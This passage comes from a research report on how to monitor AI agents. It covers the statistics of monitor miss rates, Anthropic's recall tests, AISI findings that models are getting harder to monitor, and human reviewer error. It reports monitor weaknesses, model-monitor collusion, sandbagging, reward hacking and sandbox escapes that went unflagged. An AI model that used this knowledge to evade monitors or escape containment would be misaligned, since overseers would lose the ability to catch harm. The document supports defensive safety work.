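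As with random audits, that selection method is the most valuable part of the check because it can reach cases that a colluding monitor has scored low. The weak point is the amount of reading. At five minutes each, 40 hours would cover 480 transcripts, which is enough to expose a monitor that habitually overlooks misconduct, but not one that overlooks it in one case in ten thousand. The settings Anthropic names are training and testing, so the check also provides less evidence about the monitor that watches agents at work inside the company.

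For the other check, Anthropic built a small number of scenarios in which a misaligned model, acting as monitor, might overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself, and saw nothing concerning. Anthropic says the scenarios were probably not very realistic and that Claude Opus 4.6 did most of the grading. If the whole Claude family shares a weakness, the grader may have it too, so repeating the check with humans or another developer's model as graders would give considerably stronger evidence.

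## Statistics: calibrating a monitor and proving its miss rate

After choosing a requirement, such as a miss rate of at most 0.5%, a developer has to set the monitor's threshold to meet it and then show that the monitor meets it. The method for setting the threshold depends on what the monitor's scores mean.

### When a monitor's probabilities have to be right

A monitor is calibrated if the probabilities it reports match how often the cases are harmful. For example, about 1% of the cases it gives a probability of 1% should be harmful. The table compares two hypothetical monitors on the same 61,100 cases, 31 of which are harmful. Monitor A is calibrated, while monitor B always reports a tenth of the true probability.

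| Cases | Harmful | Actual share | Monitor A reports | Monitor B reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1 | 0.002% | 0.002% | 0.0002% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 20 | 20% | 20% | 2% |

Both monitors rank the cases in the same order, so they have the same ROC curve. If reviewers audit the 100 most suspicious cases, they read the same 100 with either monitor and find the same 20 harmful ones. Calibration makes no difference when the number of audits is fixed.

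It does matter when the reported probability decides whether an audit takes place. Suppose an audit costs 1 unit and a missed harm costs 10,000, for example €20 of a reviewer's time against €200,000 of damage. Auditing a case that is harmful with probability *p* saves 10,000 × *p* on average, so the audit is worthwhile if *p* is above 0.01%. (If reviewers recognised only 80% of the harm they read, the cutoff would rise to 0.0125%.)

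With monitor A, the developer audits everything except the 50,000 cases in the top row and misses one harmful case. The total cost is 11,100 for audits plus 10,000 for the miss, or 21,100. Monitor B reports 0.01% only when the true probability is 0.1%, so the developer audits 1,100 cases and misses six harmful ones. That costs 61,100, the same as auditing every case.

Most developers could not carry out 11,100 audits. If reviewers have time for only 50, the ranking determines which cases they read, and the cost calculation shows what extra reviewers would be worth. In this example, auditing the 10,000 cases with a 0.05% chance of harm would cost 10,000 and prevent 50,000 in damage.

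Calibration also matters when several monitors feed one queue. If monitors A and B watch different agents, and B rates a case at 2% when its actual chance of being harmful is 20%, that case goes behind one that A correctly rates at 5%. The combined ranking is then wrong even if each monitor ranks its own cases perfectly.

A developer may also want to estimate the risk remaining after the audits by adding up the reported probabilities of all the cases nobody read. A's probabilities give one expected harm, which is correct. B's give 0.6, but the true number is six.

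B's error would be easy to notice and correct, because the audited cases would turn out to be harmful ten times as often as B predicted. Errors confined to low probabilities are much harder to find. If reviewers read all 10,000 cases in the second row and found five harmful ones, the underlying rate of harm could still plausibly be from about 0.016% to 0.12%.

A monitor's probabilities also depend on the base rate of harmful actions. Developers often test monitors on sets in which a large share of the cases are harmful, since a realistic set would contain almost none. Suppose a monitor calibrated on a set that is half harmful gives an action a 99% probability of being harmful. If only one action in a million is harmful in real use, the same evidence implies a probability of about 0.01%. If one in ten million is harmful, it implies about 0.001%, which is well below the cutoff for an audit.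 The probabilities are therefore only as trustworthy as the developer's estimate of how often agents attempt harm, which for deliberate sabotage is little better than a guess. The miss rate doesn't depend on the base rate, so a developer can make guarantees about it without that estimate.

### Setting a threshold with conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, describe a way to choose a threshold that keeps an error rate below a chosen limit. It works with any score, calibrated or not. For a monitor with a target miss rate of 5%, a developer would proceed as follows:

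1. Collect harmful cases that played no part in building the monitor, say 199 of them, and have the monitor score each one.
2. For each possible threshold, count how many of the 199 cases the monitor would miss.
3. Add one to the number of misses and one to the number of cases, then divide. Nine misses give (9 + 1) ÷ (199 + 1), or 5%.
4. Choose the highest threshold at which the result is no more than 5%. Here, that is the highest threshold that misses no more than nine cases.

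The added case stands for the next harmful case, which the monitor has not yet scored. If that case comes from the same source as the other 199, each of the 200 is equally likely to be the unscored one. A threshold that misses at most 5% of the 200 therefore has at most a 5% chance of missing it. Because its score is unknown, the method counts it as a miss, which is the worst case.

A target of 0.5% requires at least 199 cases, even if the threshold misses none of them, because 1 ÷ (199 + 1) is 0.5%. With fewer cases, the method defaults to flagging everything.

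The guarantee holds on average over all the sets of cases the developer might have collected. In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues applied a 10% limit to software that marks growths in images of the gut, where the limit was on the share of each growth that the software missed. Over 1,000 random divisions of the data, the share missed averaged 9.9% with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, so the software probably exceeded the limit in nearly half of the divisions.

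The difference is larger for strict targets. If a developer sets the threshold just low enough to catch all of 199 cases, the expected miss rate is 0.5%, but there is a 37% chance that the true rate is higher. To reduce that chance to 5%, the developer needs about 600 cases.

The method also requires that lowering the threshold never increases the error. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the guarantee can fail almost completely without this condition. The monitor's own miss rate meets it, but the miss rate of the whole system, including its reviewers, may not, because a lower threshold sends reviewers more flags and leaves them less time for each. The method can therefore guarantee the monitor's recall but not the end-to-end detection probability.

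Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested the method on monitors that read a language model's output as it appears. A separate model scores how safe the output looks so far, and the monitor raises an alarm as soon as the score drops below the threshold. They mostly used the method to limit false alarms, and it kept the false alarm rate within the chosen limit on mathematics problems and two collections of harmful conversations. It also raised alarms earlier than a more complicated statistical test, typically about halfway through a faulty mathematical solution, but it caught fewer of the faulty solutions.

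Limiting false alarms did not guarantee good recall, which also depended on how outputs were scored. The monitor caught nearly everything in one collection of harmful text, where the scoring model had been trained on similar examples. In the other collection, which was scored by a general-purpose safety model, recall stayed below 80%. In mathematics, with false alarms limited to about 30%, a dedicated checking model caught over 90% of wrong solutions, while a score based on the generating model's own confidence caught about half.

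Schirmer and colleagues also set the threshold to limit misses on the mathematics problems. The miss rate stayed within the limit, but strict limits led to many false alarms. The method moves a monitor along its ROC curve without improving the curve. A developer can therefore guarantee a 0.5% miss rate even for a poor monitor, but that monitor may flag most of the harmless traffic. These experiments tested written answers, not agents' actions, and allowed false alarm rates far above the 0.1% limit in the earlier audit example.

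All of these guarantees assume that the cases used to set the threshold come from the same distribution as the cases in deployment. This assumption can fail when a developer upgrades its agents, gives them new kinds of work or writes the harmful cases itself. Suppose the threshold guarantees a 0.5% miss rate on familiar attacks, but 2% of real attacks are of a new kind that the monitor always misses. The real miss rate is then about 2.5%, five times the target.

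Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to correct for such a difference by giving more weight to the cases that are more common in deployment. But a developer can only reweight kinds of attack it has already collected, so this method can't correct for the new kind.

### How many tests prove a miss rate

If a monitor misses a share *q* of harmful cases, it catches all of *n* independent harmful test cases with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. The highest *q* for which this probability is at least 5% is the 95% upper bound on the miss rate, which is about 3/*n*. Showing a miss rate of at most 0.5%, the monitor's limit in the earlier worked example, therefore takes about 600 harmful test cases without a miss.

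One miss in those 600 tests raises the bound from 0.5% to about 0.8%, and two raise it to 1.05%. The table shows how many tests a developer needs if it decides in advance to allow a given number of misses.

| Miss rate to prove (95% confidence) | Tests if none missed | Tests if one missed | Tests if two missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 95 | 125 |
| 1% | 300 | 475 | 630 |
| 0.5% | 600 | 950 | 1,260 |
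| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 | 6,300 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,500 | 63,000 |

After a miss, a developer will probably improve the monitor and test it again. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, studied this kind of retesting for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The target was a failure probability of 0.1% with 99% confidence. Showing this takes 4,603 tests if none fail, or 6,636 if one fails. Some people had proposed that engineers should fix the fault after a failure and simply repeat the original test.

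Littlewood and Wright show that this can be too lenient, because an early failure is evidence that the software is poor. They calculate that if test 1,000 fails, the repaired software should pass about 5,600 further tests, compared with about 2,000 if the failure comes at the end. Even these figures hold only if the repair adds no new faults.

They also point out that any system will eventually pass if engineers repeat the test often enough. A monitor with a true miss rate of 0.5% passes a 600-case test about one time in 20. After 14 revisions that leave the miss rate unchanged, it is more likely than not to have passed at least once. A developer should therefore report every attempt and use new cases each time, since a monitor tuned on the old cases may have learned to catch only those.

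The number of cases can also be misleading. If a developer writes 20 attacks and has a model produce 30 variants of each, but the monitor treats all variants of an attack alike, the 600 cases amount to only 20 tests, and the upper bound on the miss rate is about 14%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) concludes that an assessor who can't rule out such correlation must eventually lose confidence as the run of successes grows in order to remain conservative, because a very long run could also mean that the tests are all alike.

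The upper bound on the failure rate also depends on the mix of cases. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) gives an example with 3,000 tests of five kinds and no failures, which puts the bound at 0.1%. Only six of the tests are of the rarest kind. If that kind makes up about 10% of real demands instead of 0.2%, the bound rises to 4%. Another 300 tests of that kind would lower it to about 0.2%.

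Nobody knows what mix of harmful acts AI agents will attempt. By Bishop and Povyakalo's formula, a developer that wants to prove a miss rate of at most 0.5% for every possible mix needs 600 tests without a miss for each kind of act, or 6,000 for ten kinds. If the developer can show that no kind makes up more than a fifth of attempts, 120 such tests of each kind are enough.

### Why the tests are synthetic

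Measuring the miss rate on real traffic, by reading a sample of the cases the monitor didn't flag, would be more convincing. But like the random audits discussed earlier, this usually fails when harm is rare. In the earlier example, one action in a million is harmful each week, and the monitor has 90% recall. The monitor misses one harmful action every ten weeks on average, so reviewers would have to read about 30 million unflagged actions to have a 95% chance of finding one.

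A smaller clean sample puts almost no limit on the miss rate. Even if a sample of 10,000 unflagged actions contained no harmful ones, the monitor could still be missing about 300 harmful actions a week. Since it catches only about one a week, its miss rate could be above 99%.

Sampling works better for common misbehaviour. If 1% of actions slightly overstep the user's instructions and the monitor misses 17% of them, a sample of 10,000 unflagged actions will contain about 17 oversteps. That is enough for a rough estimate of the miss rate for small oversteps, but the miss rate for sabotage may be quite different.

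Developers therefore test monitors on synthetic cases, where they can choose the share of harmful cases and know in advance which ones are harmful. The miss rate on these cases equals the real miss rate only if they are as hard for the monitor to recognise as real ones and contain the same mix of attacks. A staged attack may be easier to flag because its author made the harm obvious or the setting artificial, or harder because its author removed clues that a real agent would leave.

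Engineers who test self-driving cars in simulators have the same problem. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) says that developers need a rigorous argument that simulated data match data from the field, and that photorealistic images are not necessarily realistic. For an AI monitor, a developer could compare the scores of staged cases with those of real incidents of the same kind. This is possible for accidents, but there are hardly any real cases of deliberate sabotage.

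More tests with staged attacks don't remove the doubt about whether real attacks resemble them. Suppose there is one chance in ten that real attacks are so different that the monitor misses 10% of them. The expected miss rate on real attacks is then at least 1%, even if the monitor catches a million staged attacks in a row.

A small driving experiment illustrates both the statistical limit and the problem of test coverage. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) built a monitor for pedestrian-detection software and tested it in 200 simulated scenarios. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios, which by their calculation still allows a true rate of up to 3.6% per run. (The 3/*n* rule gives 3%, but they used a two-sided interval, which gives a higher figure.) In 100 difficult scenarios, the pedestrian software failed 31 times and the monitor caught 29 of the failures. With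 only 31 failures to measure from, the true miss rate could be as high as 21%.

Both misses occurred because the software confidently classified a pedestrian as another object, such as a statue, and the monitor had no rule against that. The monitor's real miss rate therefore depends on how often this mistake occurs on the road, which the simulated scenarios could not show.

### The argument that testing can't prove very high reliability

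Software engineers debated the limits of testing long before AI monitors existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, is the best-known case against relying on testing. Their example is an aircraft control system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. A system that just met this limit would run for about ten billion hours between failures. Testers would wait over a million years on average to see a failure with one copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

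Fixing faults as they appear doesn't shorten the wait enough, because the frequent faults show up first and the rare ones remain. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of operation.

Redundancy doesn't solve the problem either. Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can show by testing that several programs fail independently. If three programs voted on each output and failed together once in ten million hours, engineers could test them for 100 years, most likely see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that they fail independently. A developer that multiplies the miss rates of two monitors to claim a very low joint rate has the same problem, because the multiplication assumes that the monitors miss independently.

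Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian statistics, in which test results update an earlier belief. If someone starts with no opinion about a program and it runs for 1,000 hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 is only 50%. An assessor can conclude from a feasible test that a program is extremely reliable only if they were nearly convinced beforehand. Evidence about how the program was made adds little. For example, if a method has produced ten reliable programs out of ten, someone with no earlier opinion should give the next one an 11/12 chance, or about 92%, of being reliable.

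Ashmore (2014) replies in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard. Butler and Finelli themselves allow an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but run quickly in tests. If the aircraft system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the million years of testing would shrink to 16 days.

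AI monitors are much closer to this exception than to the aircraft system. A monitor may face only a few real harmful attempts a year, but it can be tested on thousands of staged ones in a day. The requirement is also far less strict than one in a billion. By the same Bayesian reasoning, a monitor that has caught 600 out of 600 cases has a 99.7% chance of catching both of the next two, if they are like the 600.

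Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back at the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny that they ever set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They accept that cheap computing has made much longer tests feasible, but say that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test setup is sound and judges the results correctly. For AI monitors, the largest of these doubts is probably whether synthetic attacks are realistic.

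Another reply is that a simple program may have no faults. If an assessor is 90% sure of this, the program has at least a 90% chance of never failing, however long it runs. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that the argument applies to machine learning, because people find failures in these models too easily. It could still apply to a short program that blocks every command to delete a backup. This is a good reason to use fixed rules wherever they can express what is forbidden.

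Some statisticians try to make the beliefs an assessor holds before testing less arbitrary. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes an approach in which the assessor states only a few beliefs, such as being 80% sure that the failure rate is below some value. The method then finds the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with those beliefs and the test results. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) extends this approach to predicting whether software will keep working without failure. The approach guards against careless optimism, but the assessor still has to justify the stated beliefs.

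Human reviewers are the slowest part of the chain to test. If they receive ten staged cases a week, as in the earlier audit example, putting 600 cases through the whole chain takes 60 weeks. The developer will probably have replaced both the agent and the monitor by then. Showing that the chain meets the earlier aviation target of at most one miss in 11,000 would take about 33,000 cases without a miss, or more than 60 years at that pace.

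Littlewood and Strigini prefer to design the surrounding system so that no software has to be extremely reliable. They cite British nuclear industry guidelines that forbid engineers from assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. The equivalent for AI agents is to restrict what an unstopped attempt can do. In the earlier example, tighter access raised the permitted share of undetected attempts from 1% to 10%. If the monitor is allotted half of that share, the developer has to prove a miss rate of at most 5% instead of 0.5%, which takes about 60 tests without a miss instead of 600.

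## Experiments: how often monitors and human reviewers miss

As far as GovAI knows, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published information about their offline monitoring. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview gives results for more than a dozen test sets. The results vary widely, and most fall short of the 99.5% recall required in the earlier worked example.

### Anthropic's tests of its own monitors

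Anthropic ran two offline monitors, both built on Claude Opus 4.6, on its staff's use of the model. One reads only the completion, which is what the agent writes at a single step, including its reasoning. The other also reads the prompt, which contains the request and the session so far. The table shows Anthropic's main results, using the later version of the second monitor.

| Monitor | What the test set contains | Size | Recall |
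|---|---|---|---|
| Completion only | Conversations with models that Anthropic had trained to undermine it | 3 models | 3 of 3 |
| Completion only | Reasoning from attempts at harmful side tasks, selected for stealth | Not given | 96% |
| Completion only | Single pieces of synthetic reasoning about high-stakes actions | Not given | 72% |
| Prompt and completion | Attacks that staff wrote for an internal exercise | 5 | 5 of 5 |
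| Prompt and completion | Real internal transcripts with reckless behaviour or a security risk | 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Prompt and completion | Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | Not given | 100% |
| Prompt and completion | Attempts at harmful side tasks, with the agent's extended reasoning | Not given | 97% |
| Prompt and completion | Successful side tasks by Mythos Preview in a Linux test environment | 69 | 93% |
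| Prompt and completion | Hard cases from a fixed benchmark for monitors | 20, three runs each | 87% |

On ordinary internal traffic, the first monitor flagged 1.2% and the second 1%.

The perfect score on five cases shows, at 95% confidence, only that recall is above about 55%. For the three models, the corresponding limit is 37%. The monitor missed five of the 69 cases, about 7%, and the true miss rate for such cases could be as high as 15%. Even the measured 7% is 14 times the 0.5% that the worked example allowed.

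The only row based on real misbehaviour has one of the lowest scores, five of seven (71%). With so few cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 34% to well over 90%. Auto mode, a different monitor, caught 83% of its 52 real cases. Neither result proves that real cases are harder than synthetic ones, but a developer shouldn't assume that the 100% score on synthetic transcripts will hold for real ones.

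The 72% has a different explanation. In some of these cases, the agent considered a harmful action in its reasoning but decided against it, and the monitor did not flag the case. Anthropic wanted such cases flagged if the signal was clear enough. A developer that cared only about harmful actions would not count them as misses, so the measured recall depends partly on what the developer wants flagged.

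The side tasks in the table come from *SHADE-Arena*, a test set of 17 pairs of tasks in simulated work environments. Each pair consists of an ordinary job and a harmful one for the agent to carry out alongside it. If a monitor either caught every attempt at a given pair or missed every one, even a perfect score would be consistent with a miss rate of about 16% on similar harmful tasks.

In the first tests in *SHADE-Arena*, the best monitor could tell a harmful transcript from a harmless one 87% of the time when given one of each. *SHADE-Arena* found that monitors were good at noticing subtle attacks but sometimes accepted an obviously false justification for a harmful act, or overreacted to small mistakes in harmless work. The first error resembles auto mode's tendency to accept a vague request as permission for a drastic action.

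### Longer transcripts and a more suspicious monitor

Recall also depends on how much the monitor reads. When Anthropic put 200,000 tokens (word fragments) of harmless transcript before the hard benchmark cases, recall fell from 87% to 63%. On a set of Anthropic's own cases, recall was 87% with either 200,000 or 400,000 extra tokens. Length therefore lowers recall much more for some kinds of case than for others. A developer whose agents work for days should test its monitor on transcripts as long as those agents produce.

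Anthropic first ran the second monitor without letting it reason before its verdict. When Anthropic let it reason, recall rose from 70% to 93% on the 69 Linux cases and from 89% to 94% on *SHADE-Arena* attempts without extended reasoning. But the monitor also flagged more ordinary traffic, 1% instead of 0.3%. The reasoning very likely made the monitor better, since a gain of 23 points is large, but some of the improvement may come from flagging three times as much.

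A false alarm rate of 1% is ten times what the earlier audit example allowed for a monitor whose filter, like Anthropic's, discards 95% of flags. The comparison is rough because Anthropic counts pieces of traffic, while the example is based on actions.

### How the choice of test cases changes the answer

In *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested how much a monitor's score depends on how testers generate synthetic attacks. The same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on the method. A developer that needed a miss rate of at most 0.5% would approve the monitor based on the lowest result, but the highest is 46 times that limit. According to AISI, showing that synthetic attacks represent harmful activity in deployment is a difficult, unsolved problem.

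Control evaluations and expert stress tests have found recall far below the averages in Anthropic's table in the hardest cases.

Testing a monitor on real cases avoids the problem of realism, but the test can include only cases that someone has noticed. According to GovAI, OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees independently flagged. GovAI objects that this means little if employees catch only the obvious cases. The same concern applies to a monitor that AISI built to count how often models cheat in its evaluations. AISI estimated the monitor's miss rate from cheating that people had found by hand, and it sensibly treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

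Suppose that agents cheat 100 times and people find only the 40 most obvious cases. If the monitor catches 38 of those 40 but only 30 of the other 60, its true recall is 68%, but people who test it on the cases they found will measure 95%.

Testing one transcript at a time can hide another kind of miss. Stein, Brown and colleagues point out in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* that some failures, for example in misuse campaigns or covert sabotage, become visible only when an auditor compares several transcripts. A monitor could judge every transcript in such a campaign correctly by its test's standards and still miss the campaign.

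These problems are manageable for accidents. Next month's careless deletions will probably look much like last month's, so recall on a good collection of past accidents is a fair forecast. Deliberate harm is different because the agent chooses the act, and a capable agent with some idea of what the monitor overlooks would favor such acts. Recall of 97% on *SHADE-Arena* is therefore evidence about similar attempts, but it sets no lower limit on recall for the acts such an agent would choose. The developer has to argue separately that its agents lack the knowledge, skill or inclination to choose acts the monitor would miss.

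### Agents that are harder to monitor

A monitor's miss rate also depends on the agent it watches, so it can rise when only the agent changes. Researchers call the agent's side of this monitorability. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular AI system. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, distinguishes it from faithfulness, which is whether a model's written reasoning accurately describes how the model reached its answer. The paper argues that, for most practical purposes, faithfulness doesn't need to be established as long as the reasoning lets an observer tell whether the model will do harm. Monitorability is the more useful concept for a safety target because the formula for *D* includes detection but not faithfulness.

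AISI reported in December 2026 that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

One of these properties is that models have to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. The institute tested how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier model, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技. If an agent can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, a monitor that relies on reading that reasoning has less to read.

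Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this ability by giving explicit instructions, so its figures don't show how often models do this unprompted in ordinary use.

A third experiment tested detection directly. AISI told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can reach. A monitor read the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 actually made succeeded without a flag. The figure was below 15% for earlier models and 32% for an unidentified newer model.

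In terms of the earlier formula, the 45% figure combines the chance that an attempt does harm with the chance that nobody catches it, so it is not a miss rate. The other 55% includes attempts that failed as well as attempts the monitor flagged, so the monitor may have missed more than 45% of the successful ones. Part of the rise since earlier models may come from greater skill at getting out, with no change in how well the monitor detects it. A safety target limits the combined chance, so the rise makes the target harder to meet whichever part caused it.

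The 45% also excludes refusals, which made up 64% of Mythos 5.2's runs. About 16% of all runs ended in an unflagged escape. A requirement for cases where the agent attempts an escape should use 45%. A yearly requirement could give refusals some weight, but the model was a pre-release version with its safeguards off and instructions to escape, so its refusal rate is weak evidence of how often a deployed agent would try.

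The monitor did catch nearly all of the attempts that needed the most complex actions. A stronger sandbox may therefore improve monitoring as well as containment, because an agent has to take more observable actions to escape. This is another reason to restrict access before trying to perfect the monitor.

A more capable model usually makes a better monitor but is also harder to monitor as an agent, so a developer that upgrades only its agents should expect recall to fall. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covered newer models, including Claude Mythos 5, while according to ai.rud.is, Opus 4.6 still monitored completions from the most common agent tools. The April recall figures came partly from Mythos Preview's transcripts and may not hold for the newer models.

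### How many alarms are false

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as monitors and measured both their miss rate and their false alarm rate. Its 3,010 cases cover question answering, programming and reasoning, and each example of misbehaviour is paired with a harmless counterpart. A monitor that reacts to the topic of a case instead of the behaviour will flag both members of a pair, which raises its false alarm rate.

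In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (October 2026), Yan, Gao and colleagues collected 510 alarms from four combinations of monitor and benchmark. Between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms, depending on the combination, flagged safe behaviour.

The share of alarms that are false would be far higher on real traffic, because harm is much rarer there than in benchmarks. For example, if a quarter of the transcripts were harmful, half the alarms from a monitor with 90% recall and a 30% false alarm rate would be false. If only one transcript in a million were harmful, the same monitor would raise about 300,000 false alarms for each harmful transcript.

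Yan and colleagues also found that the monitors gave true and false alarms similar scores, so raising the threshold would have discarded genuine alarms along with false ones. This weakens the earlier case for directed audits, because a score that is very good at separating flagged from unflagged traffic may still be a poor guide to which flags to read first.

Yan and colleagues address this with a second model that reorders the alarms so that the likely false ones come first. They train it on transcripts that people have verified as safe and on unlabelled alarms. The monitor accepted the verified transcripts, but a false alarm is a safe transcript that it rejected, so the safe examples differ systematically from the false alarms the model has to find. They adjust for this by shifting the safe examples toward the kind of transcript that triggers alarms.

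The gain is modest. The method averaged 0.64 on a measure of ranking quality where a perfect order scores 1 and a random order scores about the same as the share of safe alarms, which was between 0.39 and 0.58. Reviewers who read only the first 5% of the queue would find a third more false alarms than with the best competing method, but 5% of 510 alarms is only about 25. The method keeps every alarm in the queue, so it can't discard a genuine one.

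OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* (autumn 2026) covered a study of AI models that audit agents' logs. The auditors caught about 98% of reward hacking, in which an agent games the measure of success instead of doing the task, and 71% to 81% of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. All of the sandbagging cases were synthetic. The auditors raised three false alarms for every two real catches.

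Sixty percent of those alarms were false, slightly above the range that Yan and colleagues found. A team that reads 50 cases a week would need almost two years to review the 5,000 alarms. Sandbagging is probably harder to catch than gaming a test, because an agent that holds back looks much like one that can't do the task, whereas gaming a test usually leaves a visible trick in the code. If so, a single recall figure for "misbehaviour" would hide the lower recall on sandbagging.

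### What people miss when harm is rare

In the worked example, the reviewer could miss at most 0.2% of genuine cases. Psychologists have studied comparable tasks for decades, mostly with baggage scans, medical images and simulated cockpits. Their results suggest that a reviewer would miss far more than that.

The best-known experiment on rare targets is *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005) by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner. Volunteers looked for tools among other objects on a cluttered background, roughly like an airport screener looking for a knife. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The tools were no harder to see when they were rare, but people who rarely found one gave up each search sooner.

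Other psychologists disputed how much of this effect is a failure to see the target. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, let people take back their last answer, and most of the effect disappeared. This suggests that the volunteers had often pressed the wrong key out of habit. But in later experiments with harder images, people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves. A reviewer with a transcript has time to reconsider, which should help, but a transcript is much harder to take in than a picture.

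In the earlier audit example, less than 2% of the audited flags were genuine, which is close to the share of targets in the condition where people missed 30% of them. Adding ten staged attacks to a queue of 50 would raise the share of real or staged harm to about a fifth. If the figures for images carried over, reviewers would then miss between 7% and 16% of the harmful cases. In later work, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped people stay alert through long stretches with few targets. Staged attacks would probably also work best with immediate feedback.

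### Reviewers who trust the monitor too much or too little

A reviewer usually starts with the monitor's score, and at Anthropic a model also summarises the transcripts that reach a researcher. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested how such help affects attention. Students watched gauges in a simple flight simulation, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed a problem, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. Most students also followed the aid's recommendation when the gauges contradicted it.

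Expertise reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the ratings were deliberately wrong. The least experienced group rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group rated 82% and 46% correctly.

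The dangerous case is a genuine flag with a reassuring summary. A reviewer who trusts the summary repeats the errors of the model that wrote it, so the two stages miss the same cases. A developer could have reviewers make a first judgement from the raw transcript before they see the score, though they would then review fewer cases a week.

By contrast, repeated false alarms make people less likely to respond. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) had volunteers work on a main task while alarms of different reliability interrupted them. Most responded to the alarms about as often as the alarms were true, so they ignored many genuine ones when reliability was low. If reviewers did the same with a queue in which 2% of flags were genuine, they would dismiss almost every flag.

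Professionals don't always behave like this. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined records of about 500 collision warnings at five American air traffic control centres, where nearly half of the warnings were false. They found no sign that controllers at centres with more false warnings ignored true ones or reacted to them more slowly. The controllers could see the aircraft and had often acted before the warning came. This result supports giving reviewers enough context to check a flag quickly, but it is weaker evidence about queues in which 98% of flags are false.

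### The reviewer's share of the risk budget

None of these people were reading agents' transcripts, so the exact percentages should not go into a safety calculation. The closest direct evidence is the 13.6% refusal rate among the paid testers in the auto mode trial. A specialist who expects trouble would surely do better. But the testers' command was obvious, whereas *SHADE-Arena* was built around attacks that its creators think people might overlook in a long transcript.

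If a specialist's miss rate is 7%, the lowest in the rare-target experiment, *D* can't exceed 93%, and the developer in the worked example should expect at least 0.007 serious harms a year, seven times its target. If the miss rate is 30%, the developer should expect at least 0.03 a year, thirty times its target.

Adding reviewers takes more reading time and doesn't prevent misses that all reviewers share. If each reviewer missed 30% of problems and their misses were independent, six people would have to read every case to bring the chance that all of them miss a problem below 0.2%. A team with time for 50 readings a week could then cover only eight cases. If a fifth of each reviewer's misses came from a cause that affected all of them, such as a misleading summary, no number of reviewers could bring that chance below 6%.

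A more realistic budget would let the reviewer miss several percent of attempts and make up for it elsewhere. In the example with tighter access, 10% of attempts could go undetected, so a reviewer who missed 7% would leave 3% for everything else. For the most damaging actions, the developer can also have a flag block the action automatically and ask a person only whether to release it. An inattentive reviewer then delays work instead of letting harm through, unless they release everything out of habit.

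Developers could measure their own reviewers with fairly little effort. GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of synthetic attack transcripts that reviewers escalate, out of those that reach human review. This share is the reviewer recall in the formula. Ten staged cases a week would give 130 in three months. If reviewers missed 30% of them, the developer would know the miss rate to within about eight percentage points, which is precise enough to tell whether the reviewer or the monitor is the weaker stage.

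## Risk reports: how developers argue from monitoring to low risk

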